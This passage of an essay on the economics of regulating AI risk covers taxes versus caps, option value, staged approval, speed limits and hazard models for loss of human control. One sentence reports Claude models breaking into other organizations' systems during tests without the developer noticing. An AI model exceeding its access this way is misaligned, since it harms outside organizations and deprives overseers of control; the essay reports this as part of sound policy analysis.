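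Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman's case for quantities assumes a fixed tax rate. A tax that rises with the harm does better than either a fixed tax or a cap. In the example with a d of 20, companies facing such a tax would cut 9.6 or 10.4 units. On average, this outcome is only $2 million better than the cap, while the cap is $30 million better than the fixed tax. The rising tax also requires the regulator to know how the harm changes from unit to unit. Where damage is steep, a cap gets most of the benefit with less information. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, adds that permits are strictly more efficient than taxes when the regulator is severely uncertain how fast the cost of cutting back rises.

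Tradable permits combine a fixed total with a market price. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a proposal to cap the production of computing power and robots and sell permits to the highest bidders. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) calls a cap on all AI computation harsh and unrealistic, and proposes capping only the computation used to run models for consumers. That proposal is aimed at efficiency and would not restrict the training of a dangerous model. Trading suits harms that depend on the total, such as electricity use, but it is a poor defense against catastrophe because one developer could buy enough permits to build a dangerous model.

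### What can justify a ban

Damage that rises steeply with the amount permitted justifies a cap. A ban is a cap set at zero, and it makes sense only if permitting even the smallest amount would do more harm than good.

Irreversibility can create that situation. Weitzman points out that the choice between prices and quantities would not matter if planners could continually correct their orders and producers responded at once. A regulator can raise a tax next year if it leads to too little caution against fraud, but it has no such chance after a catastrophe. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show that when nobody can undo a technology, a constant-rate tax can fail very badly if the developer has more to gain or less to lose than society does. The developer may then stay just hopeful enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop.

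Some irreversible steps also cannot be taken partially. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, cannot recall the copies. A regulator might therefore prohibit publication of a dangerous model but let customers use it on the company's servers, where the company can still withdraw it.

A ban may also be the only option when nobody can separate dangerous uses from safe ones. Suppose an AI model brings benefits of $3 billion a year but adds a yearly 1 in 200 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, an expected loss of $5 billion. A filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks a tenth of the benefits, leaving $2.7 billion. If the filter removes 90 percent of the danger, the expected loss falls to $0.5 billion, and the regulator should allow the model with the filter. If it removes only 30 percent, the expected loss is $3.5 billion and a ban is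 better. The filter must remove 46 percent of the danger to break even, and a ban justified in this way should end once filters improve past the break-even point.

The estimate of what a ban gives up can be just as decisive. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth, if the only choices are to develop AI or not. Under one common assumption about how people value extra consumption, the acceptable risk is 33 percent. If they value extra consumption less as they get richer, the acceptable risk drops to 2 percent or less. It rises again to about 25 percent if AI would also halve death rates, because people then weigh one risk of dying against another.

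Some critics oppose any rule for existential risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an overwhelming case against regulating AI for these risks now because regulation would hold back extraordinary benefits. It also cites Sunstein, who accepts a large margin of safety when nobody can put a probability on a catastrophe but wants regulators to choose the least costly means. Sunstein's view seems better, because McGinnis's objection has little force against an inexpensive measure that preserves the benefits.

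### Light rules for small harms

There is often a good case for a light rule, or no rule, on small harms. If a testing requirement cost each of 5,000 AI firms $20,000 a year, the total would be $100 million. That is twice the $50 million that small harms cost each year in the hypothetical regulator's example, so the requirement would not be worth it even if it prevented all of them. Firms can usually pay for the damage they cause, and the regulator can add a rule later if the number of harms rises.

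This reasoning assumes that the harm from one event is over before the next begins. Suppose each fraud also makes people a little less willing to trust what they see online, and a tenth of the lost trust returns each year. At 50 frauds a year, the accumulated damage levels off at the equivalent of 500 new frauds. If only 2 percent returns each year, it levels off at 2,500. Each such harm is small but no longer fully recoverable, and a regulator that counts only this year's losses will intervene too late.

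Accumulation also affects the choice between taxes and quotas. Karp and Hoel (2001) report that studies of accumulating pollutants agree that slower decay favors quotas. This effect is not always large enough to make quotas the better choice. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimated that for greenhouse gases, which accumulate for decades, a tax would bring several times the net benefits of a quota. This is because one year's emissions add so little to the stock that the damage from each additional ton hardly changes within the year.

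Totals also don't show who bears the harm. Suppose the invented regulator's $50 million in yearly losses falls on 5,000 job applicants, at $10,000 each, because hiring tools misjudge people with one kind of work history. A $60 million rule fails the cost test even if it would prevent every case, so the same people keep losing money every year. HSE limits individual risk partly to protect each person whatever the total. A regulator could similarly limit the error rate for any one group. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses another option, which is to tax AI companies and direct the revenue to the people affected. Money can replace lost wages, but an applicant whom every employer's software rejects also needs the software corrected.

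## Deciding whether to act now or wait for evidence

A regulator that expects to learn more soon still has to decide what to do in the meantime. The hypothetical regulator thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 20,000. It could impose its $2 billion measure now and repeal it if the evidence points to the lower risk, or it could wait for the evidence before acting. The better choice depends largely on which mistakes it could undo.

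### What can be undone

As *Metis AI* (2026) summarizes, Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, being able to decide differently later has value. They called this *quasi-option value*. A calculation that treats the decision as a single choice leaves it out. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) compared an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, which the owner can do only once.

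Suppose a company wants to publish a model's weights. There is an 80 percent chance that publication is safe and brings $10 billion in benefits over ten years, and a 20 percent chance that it does $30 billion of net harm. On average, publication gains

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2 billion,

so a single calculation favors allowing it. But suppose a year of testing would settle the question, and each year accounts for a tenth of the benefits or the harm. A regulator that waits gives up one year of benefits and then allows publication only if it is safe, for an average gain of 0.8 × 9 = $7.2 billion.

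The answer changes if the company keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it later. The regulator could then allow the model immediately and stop it after a year if the tests went badly. That is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = $7.4 billion, slightly more than waiting.

Rules can also be hard to undo, which is a reason to delay them. If the invented regulator can repeal its $2 billion measure at any time, it should impose it now, because the measure brings an average net gain of about $510 million even in the first year. Suppose instead that the law would stay in force for ten years whatever anyone learned, and that a one-year study would reveal the true chance of catastrophe. Ignoring discounting, the results over ten years are:

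| Loss from a catastrophe | Impose the fixed ten-year rule now | Wait a year for the study |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $5.1 billion | $13.5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $231 billion | $216 billion |

Waiting is better with the smaller loss because there is a 50 percent chance that the measure would waste money for ten years. Acting now is better with the larger loss because a year without protection costs more than ten years of a possibly useless rule.

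Waiting for evidence is valuable only if the regulator will learn something and can act on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, repeats a warning from management research that a later choice is a real option only if someone has a credible right to make it, losses in the meantime are limited, and there is still a meaningful decision to make. Waiting does not preserve an agency's option to stop a system if the agency has no legal power to do so.

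### Learning from quiet years

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-known model of waiting for evidence about AI. In the model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a constant rate λ, and each sector using the technology has a probability η of being unable to switch back.

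Society starts with a belief μ, the probability that a disaster is coming at all. While nothing happens, Bayes' rule lowers it at the rate

change in μ per year = −λ × μ × (1 − μ).

Equivalently, the odds of a disaster are multiplied by e^(−λ) for each year that passes without one. If λ is 0.1, so that a disaster would take ten years to arrive on average, and μ starts at 20 percent, then μ falls to 10 percent after about eight years without a disaster.

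A sector should adopt the new technology if the yearly damage it would suffer after a disaster is below a threshold L, measured as a multiple of the technology's quality:

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − 1/Q) ÷ (μλη) − (1/Q) ÷ (ρ − g_O)].

Here α is the new technology's advantage in that sector, Q is its quality divided by the old one's, ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. The sector gains α − 1/Q now by switching. Dividing this gain by μλη, the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves the sector unable to switch back, shows how much future loss the gain can justify. The formula applies when damage after a disaster is at least as large as the output from the new technology, so that every sector able to switch back would do so.

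Take an advantage of 1, a quality ratio of 1.5, a discount rate of 5 percent, growth rates of 3 percent for the new technology and 1 percent for the old, a belief of 0.2, an arrival rate of 0.1 and a probability of irreversibility of 0.5. Then μλη is 0.01, and

L = 1 + 0.02 × (0.333 ÷ 0.01 − 0.667 ÷ 0.04) = 1 + 0.02 × 16.7 = 1.33.

With an advantage of 1, quality equals output, so a sector should adopt if a disaster would do yearly damage of less than 1.33 times its output. A change in one input gives quite different answers:

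| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Belief falls to 0.1 after about eight quiet years, with quality held fixed | 2.0 |
| New technology grows at 4 percent instead of 3 | 1.17 |
| Arrival rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1 | 67 |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that grows faster should be adopted more slowly, for two reasons. First, they assume that damage is proportional to the technology's quality, so the damage to a sector that can't abandon it also grows faster. Second, faster growth puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years gives up a smaller share of them.

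The result has exceptions. If damage after a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption. Faster growth can also make adoption start earlier, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. In the paper's example, the first sectors would adopt after about 9 years if the new technology grows at 3.8 percent a year, and after about 18 if it grows at 2.6 percent. But full adoption would take almost 60 years at the faster rate and about 40 at the slower one. The example starts with a 20 percent chance of disaster, which Acemoglu and Lensman chose by doubling the 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from a survey of AI experts.

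Firms that bear only part of the damage would adopt the technology too early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax on each sector can correct this. In the worked example, if society's damage would be twice the sector's output and the firm's own damage equal to its output, the right tax is 0.01 × (2 − 1) ÷ 0.02, or half of output. Under a single tax, sectors may adopt in the wrong order, because the most harmful uses can be the most profitable. For example, AI disinformation on social media might damage democracy but make money for the platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman propose barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and letting the others choose freely.

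The lower the arrival rate, the longer it takes to learn from years without a disaster. At a rate of 0.001, halving the belief in a disaster would take about 800 years instead of eight. The threshold of 67 in the last row therefore lets most sectors adopt at once, while a sector with larger potential damage could wait a lifetime and learn almost nothing. The model also assumes that the danger is fixed. If each new generation of AI brings new dangers, eight years without a disaster from earlier generations provide little evidence about the next one.

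### When harms appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that their conclusion depends on this assumption. If people discover harms only by using AI, faster adoption reveals the harms sooner, which is usually a reason to adopt faster, especially when adoption is reversible.

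A 2024 draft of the article sets out the model, which has two periods. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of use and may also do damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance that the regulator finds out in the first period equals the share of the economy using it. Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which the chance of finding out is the same regardless of use.

Suppose the damage is four times the benefit, the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first, and the lab has a 50 percent chance of detecting a real danger. If the regulator can't learn more about the risk, it should allow AI when the chance of harm is below 25 percent. The table shows how much use it should allow in the first period when it can learn, for chances of harm above and below 25 percent.

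| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Full | Full | 69 percent | Full | None |
| 26 percent | None | Full | 47 percent | None | None |

At 26 percent, a regulator that can reverse course and learns only from use should allow AI everywhere, even though it expects a small loss in the first period. If it could get the answer from a laboratory, it should wait. When adoption can't be reversed, learning from use leads to a partial rollout, which is slower than an optimist would otherwise choose and faster than a pessimist would.

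Whether to wait also depends on how reliably the test detects danger. Suppose adoption is reversible and the chance of harm is 30 percent. Allowing full use now is worth 0.43 times one period's benefits. Waiting is worth 0.23 times those benefits if the test catches half of all dangers, and 0.63 times if the test is perfect. Acting now and waiting are worth the same if the test catches about three quarters of dangers.

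Gans thinks laboratory tests will be weakest where people change their behavior in response to AI. For example, a test might show that a chatbot makes it easier to cheat on homework, but not how teaching adapts over several years. This limitation applies to many small harms. A regulator can learn more from a year of complaints about a hiring tool than from any test, and can then order the company to fix the tool.

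Withdrawing the system after a catastrophe doesn't undo the damage. If the damage is 1,000 times the benefit, learning by use raises the acceptable chance of harm only from 0.1 percent to 0.19 percent. Learning can add no more than the gains from continuing safely, and the damage during the first period can far exceed those gains. Learning by use helps against catastrophe mainly if it reveals near misses or milder forms of the same failure, which the two-period model leaves out.

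Gans (2024) also argues for a middle course in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, which recommends running small-scale experiments, instead of pausing, while it is still possible to limit the damage. The regulator then has to decide how large each experiment should be.

### Approval in two stages

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out how large a test should be when the developer and the regulator disagree about the danger. A developer can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A test with more users is more likely to reveal something, but it also causes more harm while it runs.

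Suppose a million people might use a system, and the regulator expects each test user to cause a net harm of $100. A conclusive test would be worth $10 million, because the regulator could then release the system if it proved safe and withdraw it if it did not. A test with 100,000 users is certain to be conclusive, and a smaller test has a √(users ÷ 100,000) chance of being conclusive. The best test size is 25,000 users, which gives a 50 percent chance of a conclusive result. That test is worth $5 million on average and causes an expected $2.5 million in net harm.

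A developer that ignores harm to others would test on too many people. The standard economic remedy is to charge it for the harm that occurs. If the developer also expects $100 of harm per user and gains as much as society does from a conclusive test, it will choose 25,000 users on its own. But an optimistic developer expects to be charged less and would test on more people, about 56,000 if it expects $67 of harm per user and 100,000 if it expects $50.

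If the regulator knew how much harm each developer expected, it could correct for their optimism with an extra tax of $33 per user on one and $50 on the other. It can't rely on asking them, because the tax falls as a developer's estimate of the harm rises, so every developer would claim a high estimate. If the regulator charges both $33, the more optimistic developer still tests on about 36,000 people.

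A cap of 25,000 test users works for both, because each wants to test on at least that many. Such a cap is the first stage of Guerreiro and colleagues' policy. In the second stage, everyone sees the test results, and the regulator either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. If the expected harm is low enough at the start, the regulator skips the test and allows release at once. The policy also works when a developer's liability is limited to its revenue, whereas taxes charged after harm occurs become less effective.

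Guerreiro and colleagues expect charging developers for actual harm to work well when developers know much more than the regulator, mostly agree with it about the risks, and can pay for the damage. These conditions fit many small harms better than catastrophes.

Two-stage approval resembles existing practice. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes", which let firms test products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since done the same. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 before any wider release. They note that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a firm would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society.

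The policy has two important limits. Its cap is optimal given the regulator's own beliefs, so if the developer is right and the regulator is too worried, the cap gives up benefits unnecessarily. The policy also requires that the developer can undo the release. If it can't, the test results can't inform a later decision, and Guerreiro and colleagues' rule reduces to allowing only systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm.

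The number of test users is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because one person with a dangerous model may be able to do as much damage as 25,000. For this risk, the regulator should care more about who the users are, what they can do with the model and whether anyone is monitoring them.

### An adaptive speed limit

Regulators may learn both from a technology's use and from the passage of time, and they often don't know how quickly the developer is learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a policy that works under every combination of these conditions. They propose an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology by each date. The regulator raises the cap as its own evidence improves.

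The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, based only on what it knows now and expects to learn. The firm may go up to the cap and pays no tax below it.

In a simple invented example, a regulator thinks allowing more than 100,000 users is worthwhile only if the chance of serious danger is below 5 percent, and allowing more than 1 million only if it is below 1 percent. The regulator's initial estimate is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and each clean safety review divides those odds by three.

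| Clean reviews | Chance of danger | Cap on users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.6 percent | 1 million |
| 2 | 1.2 percent | 1 million |
| 3 | 0.4 percent | None |

If a review goes badly, the cap stays where it is. In the model, scaling up is irreversible, so the cap can stop further growth but can't reduce the number of users.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under such a limit, society does at least as well on average as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly. This holds whatever the firm learns in private, even if the firm ignores part of the harm or gains more than society from success. No policy can offer a better guarantee, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

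The main step in the proof is to show that when stopping early is better for a firm, it is also better for society. Suppose a firm discovers a fault at 40,000 users and decides not to go on to 100,000. Society has more to lose from the danger than the firm does, so it also benefits from the decision. The firm's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan. A tax lacks this protection because a slightly overoptimistic firm can keep paying it and keep growing.

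Among policies with this guarantee, the limit is also the only one the regulator would want to keep at every later stage. This matters because a developer that expects the regulator to give in may rush ahead or hold back to influence the next rule.

The regulator needs to know what society would gain or lose at each scale, how likely the technology is to be dangerous and what its own future evidence would look like, but not the firm's beliefs, profits or methods. These requirements are hard to meet. In the example, a regulator that started with a 4 percent probability of danger instead of 10 percent would allow a million users before any review. The guarantee is relative to the regulator's own best plan, so it doesn't protect against a bad prior. It also requires a cap that the regulator can enforce, and the proof assumes that the firm and the regulator start from the same prior, unlike the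 parties in Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

A speed limit can also give people time to reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies how productive safety research must be to justify a delay.

### Is it too early to regulate?

In 2024, California was considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models that the governor later vetoed. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball argued on practical grounds that lawmakers should wait for clearer evidence of such risks. He thought lawmakers could then write a law that fit the actual danger, and that the law would be more likely to come from the federal government. He added that he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if the evidence arrived quickly.

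Supporters of the bill replied that by then it would be too late. Ball answered that this would require three things to go wrong together:

- models would have to leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe;
- the dangerous models would have to be uncontrolled, because someone had published them, guarded them badly or built them for malicious purposes;
- governments would have to do nothing for perhaps 6 to 18 months while this happened.

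He found the leap the most believable of the three. He thought the other two were unlikely because companies can monitor how customers use their models and governments took drastic action within weeks during the pandemic.

The argument is useful because it can be put into numbers. If each event has a 30 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 2.7 percent. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a sudden leap would surprise both companies and governments. If the leap raised the chance of each of the other two events to 60 percent, the chance of all three would be about 11 percent.

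Even a 2.7 percent probability may be enough to justify a cheap measure. Suppose that if all three happened, there would be a 1 in 10 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The expected loss would be $2.7 billion. The hypothetical regulator's measure, which costs $100 million and removes a fifth of the risk, would avert $540 million of that expected loss. Ball's argument is therefore much stronger against an expensive rule than against a cheap one.

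Later events have supported some of Ball's expectations. Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to Mythos, and three large states have passed frontier laws. But Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests, and Anthropic noticed only afterward. Ball had thought such poor control unlikely at a company so focused on safety. Governments have been slower to put rules into effect than to pass them. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, but many of the duties start only in 2028, a delay about as long as the longest Ball considered.

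The more recent *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) tries to keep the benefits of waiting without its main danger. It proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on preparing to regulate well later. Governments would hire experts, build secure ways to test models and share information, and give agencies flexible legal powers.

The case for waiting is that officials are bad at predicting technology and rules are hard to change. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 US law on home audio recording mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. The case for preparing now is that an agency takes years to build. If governments start only once the danger is unmistakable, they will probably be too late for a measured response, and they may panic and regulate harshly and badly.

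Preparation seems worthwhile because it costs taxpayers money but barely slows developers, and it shortens the delay between evidence and action. Winter and Bullock go too far in suggesting that governments should spend almost without limit on it. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of a useful effect would justify the expense many times over, but that depends on the size of the effect. Preparation alone also can't prevent harms that arrive without warning, because even an agency with excellent staff can't stop them if no rule is in force.

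Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. That learning is a real benefit of not pausing. The absence of significant harm is weaker evidence for waiting, because a few years without a catastrophe tell us little about the risk of rare ones.

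### When delay multiplies the damage

Waiting does the least damage when harm grows slowly and evidence arrives quickly. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) similarly finds that in models of climate policy, waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of fast tipping points favor early action.

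AI harms can spread much faster than the climate changes, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose a new kind of fraud causes losses of $1 million a month when a regulator first notices it, and the losses grow steadily until a rule stops them.

| Losses double every | Total if the rule takes 3 months | Total if the rule takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $3.3 million | $17 million |
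| 3 months | $4.3 million | $65 million |
| 1 month | $10 million | $5.9 billion |

If losses double every year, the extra nine months cost about $14 million, which may be worth paying for a better rule. If losses double every month, the extra nine months cost almost $6 billion, and a harm that started small ends up in a higher severity class. Fraud losses can't double forever, because criminals run out of victims, but they can become very large before then.

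People tend to underestimate this kind of growth. Winter and Bullock recall that for more than a decade the International Energy Agency expected solar power's growth to level off or decline, but the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year. Officials who judge a harm by its present size will make the same mistake.

The arithmetic also shows how early a regulator has to start. Suppose it wants to stop the fraud before losses reach $100 million a month, and it needs a year to make a rule. If losses double every month, they will grow by a factor of 4,096 in that year, so the regulator has to start work when they are only about $24,000 a month. Almost any office would reasonably have more urgent work at that point. If the regulator can act in three months, it can wait until losses reach $12.5 million a month, when the evidence will be far better.

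Regulators who can respond quickly can spend longer gathering evidence. They can prepare by passing a rule in advance that takes effect only when a trigger is met, such as a given rate of growth in reported fraud or a test result showing that a system has a dangerous ability. Lawmakers can then debate the rule calmly, developers can prepare for it, and most of the cost of compliance arises only if the danger appears. The rule may not suit the danger that eventually appears, so it should expire or come up for review after a few years. If a danger could do its damage within days of the first sign, even this approach is too slow, and the protection has to be in place before the system is released.

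## Setting how strict a limit on catastrophic risk should be

A regulator that slows the development of a dangerous technology must choose how much risk to permit and how much delay to accept. In 2026 several people proposed figures for frontier AI.

### Proposals to pace frontier AI

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, list four options. They write for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The options are:

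- a temporary pause on improving models, with all computing power serving customers;
- compute floors, such as at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes;
- a lag, under which companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier;
- a risk ceiling, such as less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

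They would start with the pause, which is the simplest to enforce, and work toward the ceiling, which they consider the best rule but the hardest to apply well. A ceiling lets a developer move faster when the evidence of safety is good, as does the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose.

A ceiling of 1 percent a month is very lax by the standards of other industries. It allows a risk of about 11 percent a year, more than 11,000 times the hypothetical regulator's limit of 1 in 100,000. It looks strict only to someone who expects a far higher risk without it, as the AI Futures Project does.

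In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a general pause but proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. A regulator could judge "much stronger" by perplexity or a capability score.

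Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also put off pretraining its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days wholly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before the critical point. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, six waits of 14 days would gain 12 weeks. Six of the proposed law's waits, at 60 to 90 days each, would gain 12 to 18 months, so only the law comes close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

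### Hazard from operating and from advancing

Extra time can also increase the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, separates two sources of hazard. *State hazard* comes from operating a model and adds up for as long as the model is in use. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and depends on how far capability rises, not how fast.

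Suppose a developer makes a series of advances over ten months. Operating its models adds 0.02 a month to the cumulative hazard, and the advances add 0.2 in total. The cumulative hazard is then 0.4, which means a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. If the developer takes 20 months to make the same advances, the cumulative hazard rises to 0.6 and the chance to 45 percent. But if safety research halves both kinds of hazard on the slower path, the cumulative hazard is 0.3 and the chance is 26 percent.

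Gan treats the results of safety research as a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S).

Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The main unknown is the *productivity* of safety research, meaning how much protection a month of it adds.

### When a ceiling and a deadline fit together

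In Gan's model, a regulator promises to cap the hazard rate of catastrophe. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than a set number of months late, so that a rival cannot overtake.

The model's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The project estimates that, at full speed, development would take 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during that period. It also estimates that a regime of outside risk assessment would cut that chance to about 40 percent, and that the leading country can delay by about a year.

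Gan treats the 40 percent outcome as the result of a 12-month pause and works backward to find how productive safety research must be. A month of research with 5 percent of the lab's compute has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. This is the *fitted productivity*, and the other productivity figures are fractions of it.

The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on four steps of arithmetic:

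1. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, a catastrophe would take about 11 days on average.
2. Reducing the hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. At the fitted productivity, with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. Before rounding, the halvings take at least 17.2 months in total.
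4. The deadline allows 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57 of the fitted value.

If productivity might be lower than that, no rule can guarantee that both promises are kept. The regulator would have to relax one of them, find better safety methods or make the final model less hazardous. Even a productivity of 0.57 might not be enough, because the calculation puts all compute into safety research for 30 months and leaves none for developing the model.

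A monthly ceiling is also a poor guide to the total risk. A hazard rate of 0.0492 per month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the chance at full speed. The risk is much lower in Gan's simulations only because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator that cares about the total risk should also cap the cumulative hazard.

### Learning first, then replaying development

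One policy comes close to the theoretical minimum. For 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and does not improve its models. It then follows its original development path a year late. Because compute doubles every six months, that path now takes an eighth of the lab's compute instead of half, and the lab puts the rest into safety.

In this scenario, advancing at full speed adds a step hazard as large as the state hazard, so the lab must halve the hazard once more. It can do this by the deadline if productivity is at least 0.69. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has shown whether some other policy would work.

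At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. At full speed, the chance is 75 percent with the fitted productivity and would be higher if research were less productive.

Customers pay for this protection, because they receive nothing until development ends in month 30. A regulator that is more confident about productivity can choose a cheaper version:

| Policy | Productivity needed | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Catastrophe risk at fitted productivity |
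|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 0.69 | 100 percent | 13 percent | 2 percent |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40 percent into safety | 1.00 | about half | 4.1 percent | 8 percent |
| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5 percent into safety | 1.08 | 51 percent | 4.7 percent | 9 percent |

The last policy slightly exceeds the ceiling at the fitted productivity. Losses are much smaller over five years than over two because the services become far more valuable once development is complete.

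These costs ignore the possibility that a catastrophe would end the services. At full speed, about 93 percent of the five-year value comes after the second year. If a catastrophe ended all the services, customers would receive on average about 30 percent of the full-speed five-year value at a 75 percent risk, and about 80 percent under the strictest policy. Counting only the value of the services, the strictest policy breaks even with full speed when the full-speed risk is about 15 percent.

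### If safety research is weaker or does not transfer

If research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, meeting the ceiling takes at least 34 months, four more than the deadline allows. In that case, by Gan's formulas, no policy could guarantee a ceiling below 0.082 a month, and learning first could guarantee nothing lower than 0.18 a month, nearly four times the original ceiling.

Enforcing the original ceiling anyway might increase the risk. In one of Gan's simulations, the lab runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay below it. At half the fitted productivity, this causes a delay of 25 months and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 82 percent. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the delay is 52 months and the chance is 95 percent. The monthly hazard is lower, but the lab operates dangerous models for many more months.

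This result depends on the simulation's assumption that the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent even when research is weak. If weaker research instead makes full speed more dangerous, the ceiling lowers the risk at half productivity from 94 to 88 percent, with a 33-month delay. The regulator breaks the deadline under either assumption.

When safety research achieves nothing, compute floors raise the risk by about 5 points and a lag of 21 months raises it by 17. A one-year pause at the start still lowers the risk by about 5 points, because compute keeps growing and the lab then moves through the dangerous stages faster. Starting the pause in month 15, when the model in use is already dangerous, instead raises the risk by 8 points. The benefit of the early pause assumes that rushing does not make each advance more dangerous. If it does, catching up quickly afterward could cancel the whole benefit.

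A policy of learning first depends on early lessons protecting later models. If only half the knowledge still applies by the end, the policy needs a productivity of 1.07, so the regulator can't promise to keep risk under the ceiling even if productivity equals the fitted value. Waiting can then be better, especially if stronger models make better subjects for research. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 made little sense for this reason, since the models of the time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people in significant ways.

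Gan tests a case in which half the knowledge fades and research becomes three times as productive by the end. In this case, a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety works best if it starts in about month 9, cutting the risk from 75 to 27 percent. Starting immediately would cut it almost as much, to 30 percent. Neither pause meets the original ceiling. An immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to meet it.

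The scenario's 75 percent risk is much higher than most estimates, but assuming a lower risk does not necessarily make the promises easier to keep. If the full-speed risk is 5 percent and the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion, to 0.0018 a month, the minimum productivity is still 0.57. If the regulator keeps the ceiling at 0.0492, the minimum falls to about 0.11. The minimum therefore depends on the proportion by which the regulator wants to reduce the hazard, not on its initial size.

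### How much risk or delay is worth accepting

Gan does not put services and risk on one scale. Jones offers a way to compare them by calculating the highest one-time extinction risk worth accepting for much faster growth. Depending on the assumptions, that limit was 33 percent, about 25 percent, or 2 percent or less.

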